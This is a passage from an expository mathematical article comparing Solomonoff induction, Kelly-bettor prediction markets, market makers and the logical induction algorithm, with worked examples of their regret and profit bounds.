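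When applied to Laplace's rule, this construction produces the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The rule's forecast probabilities for a 1 are ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, and they never adjust to the alternation.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. According to *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), Putnam required a universal method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and the argument shows that no method can meet both requirements. M detects every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable.

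Any predictor that dominates all computable predictors must therefore be uncomputable. The larger pool of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a member, M, that dominates all the others. The diagonal argument fails for this pool because it requires checking whether a probability is ½ or less. Lower semicomputable probabilities are approximated by estimates that only rise, which can establish that a probability is above ½ but never that it is ½ or less.

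Enlarging the pool in this way does not make M's forecasts usable, because a forecast is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and this ratio can rise or fall as the estimates of both numbers rise. For example, the estimated forecast might go from 0.02/0.04 = 0.5 to 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 and then to 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. If one could, another program could print ones until the estimated probability of another 1 rose above ½, then print a 0, and repeat. Each run of ones would end, because M's probability of another 1 approaches 1 on any sequence that ends in endless ones. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet M would give the wrong bit a probability above ½ infinitely often, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

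Anyone using M would have to decide when to stop improving an estimate and act on it. If the stopping rule is computable, the resulting predictor is too, so the diagonal argument applies to it.

### Mixtures with a time limit

Computable versions of the mixture either limit or penalise running time. Levin proposed adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that 1,024 steps count as much as 10 extra bits. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior approximates M by limiting running time.

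A time-bounded mixture can dominate the predictors that run within its limit, but computing the mixture generally takes longer than that limit. For example, no polynomial-time predictor dominates all polynomial-time predictors. If one did, building the diagonal sequence against it would also take only polynomial time, so some polynomial-time predictor would forecast that sequence perfectly.

Mixing a much narrower pool of predictors can be fast. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, mixes a large family of predictors that look back at most d bits. The size of the family grows doubly exponentially with d, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a single tree, which is quick to update, gives exactly the same forecasts as the mixture over the whole family. The guarantee, however, covers only the predictors in that family.

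### The choice of universal machine

K(ν) depends on the universal machine. A description for one machine also works on another if a translation program precedes it, so changing machines changes K by at most a constant. With a 100-bit translator in each direction, regret bounds change by at most 69, but the weights can change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. As Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge, for any short string and any continuation, some universal machine makes M predict that continuation. After ten ones, for example, M might strongly favour another 1 on one machine and a 0 on another.

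This makes it hard to accept Hutter's description of Solomonoff's choice of prior as "rigorous, unique, formal, and universal". In a March 2026 preprint, Sterkenburg disputes that any prior is universal. He argues that a universal prediction method should be one that people could use, which M is not. If computability doesn't matter, a plain mixture over computable probability measures also learns every computable pattern, and it avoids the missing probability. Any method that people can use must favour some patterns over others, and he thinks studying which patterns a method favours is more helpful than trying to approximate M.

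Sterkenburg also doubts that M justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Convergence requires only dominance, which any mixture has if it gives every predictor a positive weight. Different weights can also produce the same mixture. In an example from Lang, one predictor is an even mixture of two others. Giving all three a weight of ⅓ produces the same forecasts as giving only the other two weight, ½ each.

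The weights do affect the size of the regret bounds, however, and the defenders have a better case on this point. Lang explains that no other lower semicomputable choice of weights can exceed 2^(−K) by more than a constant factor across the whole list of predictors. Such weights can therefore improve the bounds by at most a constant, though that constant may again be large.

Defenders mainly reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of the sequence so that it is never short. Solomonoff instead suggests building knowledge into the machine by giving useful concepts short codes. This makes the choice of machine a way to express prior beliefs, which is reasonable but means abandoning the claim that the prior is unique. The reply about long sequences holds with probability 1 if the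 data come from a computable source, but it does not hold for every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare computing M to searching the whole game of chess. Nobody can carry out that search, but programs that search a small part of the game play very well. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because perfect play in chess is a fixed target, whereas any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M on a suitably chosen machine. Approximating M also undermines the reply about long sequences. Two versions of M agree in the long run because each dominates the other, but two computable approximations may disagree forever.

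## A prediction market of proportional bettors

In a prediction market, as in logical induction, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if the answer to a question is yes. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if every trader bets by the Kelly rule, the market price equals the forecast of a Bayesian mixture in which each trader's weight is its share of the total wealth. Garrabrant and colleagues write that their method "bears heavy resemblance" to this one, although the traders in LIA need not hold beliefs about outcomes.

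### How a Kelly bettor divides its money

Suppose a bettor with $100 believes that the probability of yes is 0.8, and yes shares cost 50 cents. Spending everything on shares gives the highest expected wealth, $160, but one loss leaves the bettor with nothing, and over many such bets ruin becomes almost certain. Always betting the same small sum avoids ruin but gives up compound growth. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of its wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. John Kelly proposed this rule in 1956.

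Let q be the bettor's belief, p the price and f the share of wealth staked on yes. Each dollar staked buys 1/p shares, so the bettor's wealth changes by a factor of 1 − f + f/p if the answer is yes and 1 − f if it is no. The expected logarithm of this factor is

q ln(1 − f + f/p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (q − p)/(1 − p)

In the example, f is 0.6, so the bettor spends $60 on 120 shares and ends with $160 if the answer is yes or $40 if it is no. If q is below p, the bettor stakes (p − q)/p of its wealth on "no" shares, which cost 1 − p. In both cases, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the answer is yes and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it is no.

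The bettor could reach the same position by spending a share q of its wealth on "yes" shares and the rest on "no" shares. In the example, $80 buys 160 "yes" shares and $20 buys 40 "no" shares, so the bettor again ends with $160 if the answer is yes and $40 if it is no. A Kelly bettor therefore divides its money in proportion to its beliefs, whatever the price.

### Prices as averages and wealth as weight

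This gives a short derivation of the market price. Let the bettors' wealths wᵢ add up to 1, and let qᵢ be bettor i's belief. Together they spend Σ wᵢqᵢ on "yes" shares and 1 − Σ wᵢqᵢ on "no" shares. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares must be equal:

(Σ wᵢqᵢ)/p = (1 − Σ wᵢqᵢ)/(1 − p)

The only solution is p = Σ wᵢqᵢ, so the price is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs. The model assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price.

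The factor q/p is the bettor's probability for the outcome divided by the market's. If we treat each bettor's wealth as a prior probability, multiplying it by this factor is Bayes' rule. The market's forecasts are therefore the same as those of exponential weights with log loss and η = 1.

Here are the two experts from the first example in this account, now betting against each other with $50 each:

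| Round | Beliefs of A, B | Price | Outcome | A's wealth afterwards | B's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 | $64.29 | $35.71 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | $57.45 | $42.55 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.63 | 1 | $72.97 | $27.03 |

In round 1, A stakes $33.33 on yes at 70 cents a share, and B stakes $14.29 on no at 30 cents a share. Each stake buys 47.6 shares, so the bets match. A wins that round but loses money in round 2, when B gives a higher probability to the correct answer.

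### The market's regret

Over T rounds, the factors multiply. Bettor i's final wealth is wᵢ times the probability it gave the whole sequence, divided by the probability the prices gave it. If L is the market's total log loss and Lᵢ is bettor i's, taking logarithms gives

ln(final wealth / wᵢ) = L − Lᵢ

The market's regret relative to a bettor is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which that bettor's wealth grew. In the example, A's wealth grew by a factor of 1.46, so the market's regret relative to A is ln 1.46, or about 0.38.

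Betting only moves money around, and a Kelly bettor never goes into debt, so no bettor can end up with more than the total wealth of 1. It follows that

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ)

This is the same limit as for a Bayesian mixture. In the market, A would reach it only by winning all of B's money. No bettor can outpredict the prices by an unlimited margin, because that would require winning unlimited money from the other bettors, who have only a finite amount.

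Market prices can adjust to evidence even if no bettor's beliefs change. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event had a true probability of 0.5 in every round. The price closely followed the proportion of rounds in which the event had occurred, because money moved to the bettors whose beliefs were near that proportion. After 10 occurrences in 15 rounds, the richest bettors had beliefs near ⅔, and wealth was distributed across beliefs in the same way as a Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior. The mean of that distribution is 11/17, which is also the forecast given by Laplace's rule.

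The guarantee depends on how people bet. A Kelly bettor eventually dominates less sensible bettors whose log loss is no better than its own. But if some of the others forecast better than the Kelly bettor and bet badly, it may take their money, which can increase the market's regret relative to them. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore suggest that prediction markets should offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

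### Betting less than the Kelly amount

Many gamblers find the Kelly stakes too risky and bet only a fraction λ (lambda) of them. This is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief of λq + (1 − λ)p, a weighted average of the bettor's own belief q and the price p. For example, at a price of 0.5, a half-Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.8 stakes 30% of its wealth, the same as a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.65. The fraction λ can therefore represent how far a bettor trusts its own judgement over the market's. The price is still a weighted average of beliefs, but each bettor's weight is proportional to λᵢwᵢ.

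It is often wise to defer somewhat to the crowd. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts did better than 99.7% of the participants. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose that a bettor learn its own λ by treating its belief and the market price as two experts. A bettor that starts with equal weight on each can lose at most half its wealth, because half the weight is on a strategy that never bets. It also always has at least half the wealth that full Kelly betting would have given it at the same prices.

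When all 100 simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating and no longer settled down. It closely matched a frequency in which each outcome counts 4% less with every round that passes. Wealth was also spread more evenly, because money moved more slowly from inaccurate bettors to accurate ones.

That can be an advantage when no bettor is right. Kets, Pennock and colleagues proved in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that among full Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, all the wealth goes to the one with the lowest expected log loss, and the price converges to that bettor's belief. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and two bettors believe 0.3 and 0.8. The price then approaches 0.8, which satisfies the regret bound but is a poor forecast. In simulations where both bettors staked only 1% of the Kelly amount, both kept some wealth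 and the average price was close to 0.6.

Cautious betting does not generally make the average price correct, as had been hoped it would. *Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) shows when two such bettors both survive. The true probability must lie between their beliefs, and the bettor with the worse belief must stake a small enough fraction. In the example with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, if both stake the same fraction of the Kelly amount, that fraction must be below about 85%. Even when both survive, the average price generally differs from the true probability. The published version (2019) adds that when more than one bettor survives, the average price loses less information about the true probability than any single bettor's belief.

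### Automated market makers

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price of a share as people buy it. A cost function C gives the total that traders have paid for all the shares bought so far, and the price is the rate at which C rises with further purchases. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010), each expert corresponds to one kind of share, and an expert's losses correspond to traders selling its share, which lowers the price. The prices serve as the experts' weights. With Robin Hanson's logarithmic rule, the price of share i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/b), where sᵢ is the number the market maker has sold and b is a constant, so the weights match those of the exponential weights algorithm. Chen and Vaughan proved that if the market maker can lose at most B, and φ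 limits how fast prices change, the regret over T rounds is at most √(2BφT). For the logarithmic rule and N experts, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so the bound is 2√(T ln N). With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds this is 429, which is weaker than the earlier 152 but depends on N and T in the same way. More generally, every market maker with a convex cost function corresponds to an algorithm that minimises past loss plus a penalty for extreme weights. The limit on regret comes from the market maker's limited losses, rather than from the bettors' limited wealth as in the Kelly market.

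### When learners compete for wealth

Bettors can also change their beliefs over time. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies markets in which investors learn in different ways. In each round, one of several states occurs, with the same probabilities every time. Investors divide their wealth among assets that each pay out in one state, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. An investor survives if its share of the total wealth stays above some positive level, and vanishes if that share tends to zero.

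The study compares Bayesian learners, who start with a list of possible probabilities and bet their updated beliefs, with no-regret learners, whose average regret per round falls to zero. Here regret is relative to the best fixed division of wealth, chosen with hindsight. For any two investors n and m who start with equal wealth,

ln(wealth of n / wealth of m) = regret of m − regret of n

An investor therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than some constant. A low average is not enough.

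A Bayesian whose finite list includes the true probabilities passes this test. If it gives them a starting weight of ¼, its wealth is always at least a quarter of the wealth of an investor who knew them all along, by the same argument as for dominance. Two such Bayesians can coexist indefinitely. In one simulation, one Bayesian gave equal weight to three models and the other to four, and both lists included the true model. Their wealth should settle at a ratio of 4 to 3, the ratio of their starting weights on the true model.

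When a learner whose regret grows like ln T bets against such a Bayesian, its share of their combined wealth shrinks toward zero, even though its forecasts may approach the true probabilities. For example, when Laplace's rule forecasts tosses of a biased coin, its regret grows as about ½ ln T, so its wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls roughly as 1/√T. A hundred times as many rounds cut this ratio to about a tenth. Similarly, if one learner has regret of ln T and another has 2 ln T, the second's share shrinks toward zero when they bet against each other.

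If the Bayesian's list of models omits the truth, it settles on the closest model it has and keeps losing money because of the remaining error, so any no-regret learner will eventually take all its money. Suppose a state has a true probability of 0.7 and the Bayesian's best model gives it 0.8. The expected extra log loss is 0.028 per round, which adds up to 28 after 1,000 rounds, enough to reduce the Bayesian's relative wealth by a factor of more than a trillion.

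The Bayesian can take a long time to lose its wealth if the error is small. For an error of ε in the probabilities, Easley and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian can hold more than half the wealth for up to roughly 1/(4ε⁴) rounds against a learner with regret of √T. That is 2,500 rounds for an error of 0.1 and 25 million for 0.01. They also simulated a million rounds with the probabilities just described, against a competitor using UCB, an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly favours those with the best results. In the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time, but by the second half of the simulation UCB had nearly all of it. UCB had an advantage because the true probabilities were among its options but not the Bayesian's. When both had the same options, including the true one, the Bayesian drove UCB out of the market.

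Small errors in updating can also make a Bayesian learner fail, even when its hypotheses include the true model. In one version, the learner in each round randomly gives slightly too much weight either to the new observation or to its existing beliefs. The errors average zero but don't cancel out, because multiplying the weight of old evidence by 1.01 and then by 0.99 leaves 0.9999 of it. Errors of 1% therefore typically halve the old evidence's influence about every 14,000 rounds. The learner never becomes certain of the true model, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

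A change in the true probabilities causes a similar problem. If a state has probability ¾ for the first two thirds of the rounds and ¼ afterwards, a Bayesian choosing between these two models will typically still favour the old one at the end, because the earlier evidence outweighs the later. Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to every model's weight in round t, so that models that have lost most of their weight can regain it. With high probability, the regret then stays bounded if the true probabilities never change and grows like ln T if they change a few times. This does not help when the true model is not on the list, so they also propose a learner that starts as a Bayesian and permanently switches to a no-regret method if it falls too far behind. Its expected regret stays bounded when the true model is on the list, and its worst-case regret grows only slightly faster than √T.

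## The logical induction algorithm as a pool of traders

In the Kelly market, no bettor can outpredict the prices by much because the money available to win is limited. LIA, the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues use to build a logical inductor, similarly relies on limited money. But its traders are arbitrary programs that may bet badly or run up debts, so the algorithm has to limit their losses itself.

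### The exact criterion

A world W is an assignment of 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence published by that day true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". For example, for any sentence φ (phi), it must make exactly one of φ and not-φ true. A plausible world can still contain hidden contradictions. It may make both "the millionth digit of π is 3" and "the millionth digit of π is 7" true, until the published sentences rule this out. No program can detect all such contradictions, but a program can check the rules for "and", "or" and "not" on any finite set of sentences.

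A trader's order for day n is a set of formulas, one for each sentence it trades. Each formula gives the number of shares to buy as a function of the prices through day n, with negative numbers for sales. The formulas combine prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by a value that is at least 1. These operations make every order a continuous function of the prices.

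In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader compares the price of φ with the price of not-not-φ, which is true in exactly the same worlds. If the prices differ by δ, the trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5 cents, so it gains 1 cent in every plausible world.

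In general, if Tᵢ is the trader's order on day i, its gain in world W is

W(Tᵢ) = Σ (shares of φ bought) × (W(φ) − price of φ)

where the sum covers all the sentences in the order. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁) + W(T₂) + … + W(Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. A trader's profit may exist only on paper, because the definition also counts gains in worlds that the deductive process later rules out.

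### Budgeter

Budgeter, the first of LIA's three parts, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. It modifies the trader's orders so that its net worth never falls below −b in any world that is plausible at the time. Each day, the trader's remaining money in a world is b plus its net worth there. If the day's order could lose more than this in some plausible world, Budgeter scales down the whole order until it cannot.

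Suppose the budget is $5 and the trader is already down $3 in one plausible world. An order that could lose another $4 in that world exceeds the remaining $2, so Budgeter halves it. Without the halving, the trader would be down $7, more than its budget, so Budgeter blocks all its later orders.

The block is permanent, even if the deductive process rules out that world the next day. A small budget can therefore shut out a trader that would have done well. No general procedure can compute in advance how much a trader will risk, so LIA runs every trader at every whole-dollar budget. If a trader's net worth always stays above −b, a budget of b leaves its orders unchanged.

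### TradingFirm

TradingFirm adds all the budgeted traders together. This requires a list of the efficiently computable traders, but no general procedure can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, that trader makes no trades that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and only those.

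Trader k joins the firm on day k. The firm's order on day n is

Σ 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b)

where the sum covers traders 1 to n and all budgets b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Over all traders and budgets, the weights add up to 1.

Although there are infinitely many budgets, TradingFirm can compute the sum in finitely many steps. There is a limit to how much a trader can lose by day n, and any budget above that limit leaves its orders unchanged. If trader 3 cannot have lost more than $40 by then, all its copies with budgets above $40 place the same order, so TradingFirm can treat them as one copy with their combined weight of 2^(−43).

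### MarketMaker

MarketMaker receives the firm's order and sets the day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing from it. The order consists of formulas, so MarketMaker can calculate what the firm would buy or sell at any prices before setting them.

One can adjust a set of prices by raising each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowering it by the number the firm would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, since any other trade would change the price. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so the firm can't profit from these trades in any world.

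For example, suppose trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares of a sentence when its price is p, trader 2 orders 0.3 − p shares, and neither is near the limit of any budget. Their weights, added up over all budgets, are ½ and ¼. If nobody else trades the sentence, the firm orders

½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p)

shares, which is zero when p is 0.70. At that price, trader 1's weighted purchases equal trader 2's weighted sales. The price is a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.3, as it would be in a Kelly market, but only because these two traders happen to bet in a way that reveals a belief.

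The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) on day n in any world. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist close to the exact ones. The order contains only finitely many sentences, so MarketMaker can check every combination of true and false for them.

Forecasting theorists had already used this idea in defensive forecasting, where a forecaster picks a probability at which a continuous betting strategy cannot gain. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows a parallel result for ordinary assets. For every computable trader that states its positions exactly, some computable series of prices never gives it a profit. The price falls whenever the trader holds shares and rises whenever it has bet on a fall. Suppose the price starts at $100 and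 moves 10% at each step. A trader that holds one share loses $10 when the price falls to $90, and if it then bets against one share, it loses $9 when the price rises to $99. Svozil's trader commits to its position before the next price appears, so the market can move against it. LIA's traders respond to the same prices that MarketMaker is setting, which is why MarketMaker needs Brouwer's theorem.

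LIA repeats these steps every day and uses MarketMaker's prices as its probabilities. The published sentences affect the prices only through Budgeter. Before a sentence is published, its buyers and sellers both risk money. Afterwards, traders can buy it below $1 without risk in any plausible world, while those who keep selling it use up their budgets, so its price moves towards $1.

### How much one trader can gain

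The proof that LIA works also contains an explicit limit on each trader's profit. In any world, the firm's total gain is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never reaches $1. This total is the weighted sum of the gains of all the budgeted traders. A trader with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the weighted losses of all of them together are at most

Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = 2

Now suppose that trader k with budget b has gained G dollars in some plausible world. The others have lost at most $2 between them, after weighting, and the firm has gained less than $1, so

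2^(−k−b) × G − 2 < 1

G < 3 × 2^(k+b)

This limit applies on every day and in every plausible world, counting from the trader's admission on day k. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state the limit as a theorem, but it follows from their Lemma 5.1.3, which limits the firm's gain, and the proof of Lemma 5.3.3, which limits the other traders' losses. They need only the weaker conclusion that no efficient trader can exploit LIA's prices. If one did, a copy of it with a large enough budget would gain without limit, and so would the firm, which Lemma 5.1.3 rules out.

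For example, suppose trader 10 sells the overpriced shares in distant digits of π described earlier, makes an average profit of 10 cents per share, and never needs more than its $5 budget. It would reach the limit by the time it had sold 983,040 shares. The limit is in dollars, so converting it into regret requires a trader whose profits match an expert's advantage over the prices.

Each extra dollar of budget doubles the limit on a trader's gain, but much of this increase is avoidable. Suppose trader 10's net worth always stays above −$20. With a budget of $20, the limit on its gain is about $3.2 billion. A trader that places the same orders at one twentieth of the size is also efficient and needs a budget of only $1. If this smaller trader is number 12 on the list, it gains less than $24,576, so the original trader gains less than 20 times that, or $491,520, from day 12 onwards.

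### How the weights compare

The limits for the different pools all depend on a member's starting weight w:

| Pool | Members | Starting weight w | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, log loss | N experts | 1/N if equal | Regret at most ln(1/w) |
| Solomonoff's mixture | All lower semicomputable predictors | 2^(−K(ν)) | Regret at most ln(1/w) |
| Kelly market | Bettors | Share of total wealth | Wealth grows at most 1/w times |
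| LIA | Efficient traders at every budget | 2^(−k−b) | Gain below 3/w dollars |

LIA's limit is measured in money and a regret bound in log loss, so they are on different scales. LIA's limit looks much weaker because it has no logarithm. A Kelly bettor that starts with 2^(−15) of the wealth can multiply its money by up to 32,768, which is a regret of only ln 32,768 ≈ 10.4. A trader in LIA with the same weight can gain up to three times 32,768 dollars.

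The weights differ greatly, however, because K(ν) is the length of a description and k is a position on a list. There are about a million 20-bit strings, so a trader with a 20-bit description might be number one million on the list. Solomonoff's mixture gives a predictor with a description of that length a weight of about one in a million, while LIA gives trader one million a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), even before dividing it among budgets.

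The proof does not need such tiny weights. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 2^(−k), the total would still be 1 and the same argument would limit the gain to 3k(k + 1) × 2^b. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, that is $10,560. For trader one million with the same budget, it is about 10^14 dollars, whereas the original limit has about 300,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than efficiency.

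Exponential weights and Solomonoff's mixture adjust a member's weight after every outcome, but TradingFirm's weights never change. Instead, a trader that keeps losing eventually exhausts its budgets, while one that has won money can afford larger orders but gains influence only if its program places them.

### Traders that make no forecasts

The main difference between LIA and the older pools is how much each member has to predict. In exponential weights, every expert must forecast every outcome. In Solomonoff's mixture, each predictor assigns probabilities to every possible string of bits, so a predictor that captures one regularity must also predict the rest of the sequence. A LIA trader sees the pooled prices and can correct a single mistake in them. Garrabrant and colleagues call this principle "keep the experts small".

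Suppose a share of φ costs 50 cents and a share of not-φ costs 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth $1 and the trader gains 20 cents immediately. The trade doesn't require forecasting whether φ is true, waiting for a proof, or using any information about what φ means.

To make the order continuous, let s be the sum of the two prices and let the trader buy 1 − s shares of each sentence. When s is 0.8, it buys 0.2 shares of each for a total of 16 cents, and they are worth 20 cents. When s is 1.1, it sells 0.1 shares of each for a total of 11 cents and owes 10 cents. Its gain is always (1 − s)², so it never loses money and a budget of $1 is enough.

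The limit on this trader's gains also limits how inconsistent the prices can be. If the trader is number 10 on the list of traders, the values of (1 − s)² from day 10 onwards add up to less than 3 × 2^11, or 6,144. From then on, the prices of a sentence and its negation must therefore add up to within 0.1 of 1 on all but fewer than 614,400 days, although those days may come at any time. The trader can check a different sentence each day, so the limit also covers errors spread over an infinite list of sentences, as long as a program can produce the list efficiently.

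An ordinary pool gets this kind of consistency from its experts. If every expert's probabilities for φ and not-φ add up to 1, so do the weighted averages. Many other logical relationships are hard to discover, and no efficient expert could satisfy all of them. LIA doesn't need such an expert because each trader has to enforce only one pattern.

LIA needs little information about what sentences mean. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, basic sentences are named only by numbers, and the deductive process might publish that sentence 8517 is false and that at least one of sentences 92305 and 19666 is true. From a stream of such statements about arithmetic, LIA eventually develops accurate probabilities for arithmetical claims. If the statements come from set theory instead, it does the same for claims about sets.

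This freedom does not make the individual traders better at forecasting. If no efficient program can find a pattern in a set of sentences, no trader can either.

### How LIA escapes the diagonal argument

The diagonal argument shows that no computable predictor can do well on every computable sequence. LIA is computable, but it pools only efficient traders and takes longer to run than they do.

Suppose there is a sentence for each day like the one in the earlier example, which is true exactly when its own price that day is below 50 cents. A trader that could calculate LIA's prices in advance would know which sentences were true. It could buy the true ones for less than 50 cents and sell the false ones for 50 cents or more, making at least 50 cents a share. The rule that orders must be continuous would not prevent this, because it applies to how an order responds to the market's prices, and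 this trader would place a fixed order based on its own calculation.

If LIA ran in polynomial time, an efficient trader could follow this strategy and exploit it, placing new bets as the deductive process settled the old ones. LIA therefore cannot run in polynomial time. The same argument applies to every logical inductor whose deductive process eventually settles such sentences. An efficient trader can read LIA's prices but cannot calculate them in advance, so the continuity rule still constrains it and the price can settle near 50 cents.

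Svozil proves a similar result for ordinary assets. If a program generates a price that changes at every step, a trader that can run the program in time can profit at every step. Every trader has some market it cannot beat, but another trader can beat that market. The outcome depends on whether the trader or the market can compute the other's next move.

LIA therefore lies outside its own pool, as Solomonoff's mixture would if it covered only computable predictors. Sterkenburg notes that moving to less and less computable methods does not solve the problem, because the diagonal arguments reappear at every level. LIA has the advantage that a program can run it. But its guarantee does not cover traders as slow as LIA itself, and someone with enough time to run LIA could also run a trader that beats it.

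### Computable and uncomputable versions

LIA is computable and Solomonoff's mixture is not, but this is not the essential difference between the two methods, because each has both computable and uncomputable versions. Limiting the running time of Solomonoff's predictors makes the mixture computable. Removing the time limit on traders, so that the pool contains every computable trader, makes logical induction uncomputable. A trader in that pool could exploit any computable market by calculating its prices, however long that took. TradingFirm also could not list the traders, because no program can list exactly those programs that always finish.

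Garrabrant and colleagues say that the polynomial-time limit on traders is not crucial to the definition. The same construction with linear-time traders, whose running time grows in proportion to n, would give a logical inductor that could run faster but would learn fewer patterns.

The problem would remain nontrivial without the time limit. Some traders could then search for proofs far beyond what the deductive process had published, but prices would not have to reach their final values on the first day. The criterion allows every trader a finite profit, so the market could still misprice any given sentence for a long time before correcting it.

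## How a logical inductor's limiting beliefs dominate Solomonoff's prior

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences, while Solomonoff's mixture M assigns them to bit strings. To compare the two, Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the formal language, each a basic sentence about which the axioms prove nothing. If bᵢ stands for "the ith bit is 1", the string 01101 corresponds to the sentence "not b₁ and b₂ and b₃ and not b₄ and b₅". The inductor's probability for that sentence is its probability that the sequence begins with 01101.

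These prices change from day to day, but each approaches a limit. If a price moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly buying a share near 40 cents and selling it near 60, gaining about 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share. The limiting prices, written P∞, also obey the laws of probability. For example, P∞(x0) and P∞(x1) add up to P∞(x), whereas M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). As with M, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio P∞(x1)/P∞(x).

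### Sentences that the axioms leave open

The logical induction criterion does not restrict the prices on any single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still satisfies the criterion if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero. This change affects a trader's total gain by only a finite amount, so it cannot turn a bounded gain into an unbounded one.

The limiting belief P∞(φ) is above 0 if the axioms do not refute the sentence φ, and below 1 if they do not prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. Suppose the price of a sentence that the axioms do not refute fell towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. By the time the price fell below a tenth of a cent, the trader would own ten shares and would have spent less than $1. Some plausible world always makes φ true, and the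 ten shares would be worth $10 in that world. As the trader bought more shares, their value there would keep growing, but the trader could never lose more than $1. The trader would therefore exploit the market.

If the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ, the deductive process never decides it, so shares in φ never pay out. The argument works only because the definition of exploitation counts unrealized profits. The comparison with Solomonoff's prior M also depends on this, because the deductive process never outputs the value of any bit.

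Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ is uniformly non-dogmatic. If a program can list a set of sentences that are consistent with the axioms and with one another, P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them being true together. This is stronger than non-dogmatism about single sentences, which does not guarantee a positive probability for a theory with infinitely many axioms. For example, if P∞ treated each axiom of set theory as a separate coin toss, the probability that all of them were true would be zero.

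The proof uses a family of traders, one for each whole number k. Trader k buys shares in claims of the form "the first n sentences on the list are all true". It buys at most k + 1 shares, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it never spends more than $1. If the limiting prices of these claims came arbitrarily close to zero, each trader k would eventually buy all k + 1 shares. In a world where the whole list is true, those shares are worth k + 1 dollars, so the trader gains at least k dollars.

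None of these traders exploits the market alone, because each has a limited gain. But a single efficient trader can copy many of them at reduced size: trader 2 at half size, trader 8 at a quarter, trader 24 at an eighth and so on. Together the copies risk at most $1, but the first gains at least $1, the second at least $2, the third at least $3 and so on, without limit. The combined trader would therefore exploit the market, which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor.

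### The Occam bounds

The same method shows that simpler sentences keep a higher minimum probability. Let K(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ. If the axioms do not refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−K(φ))

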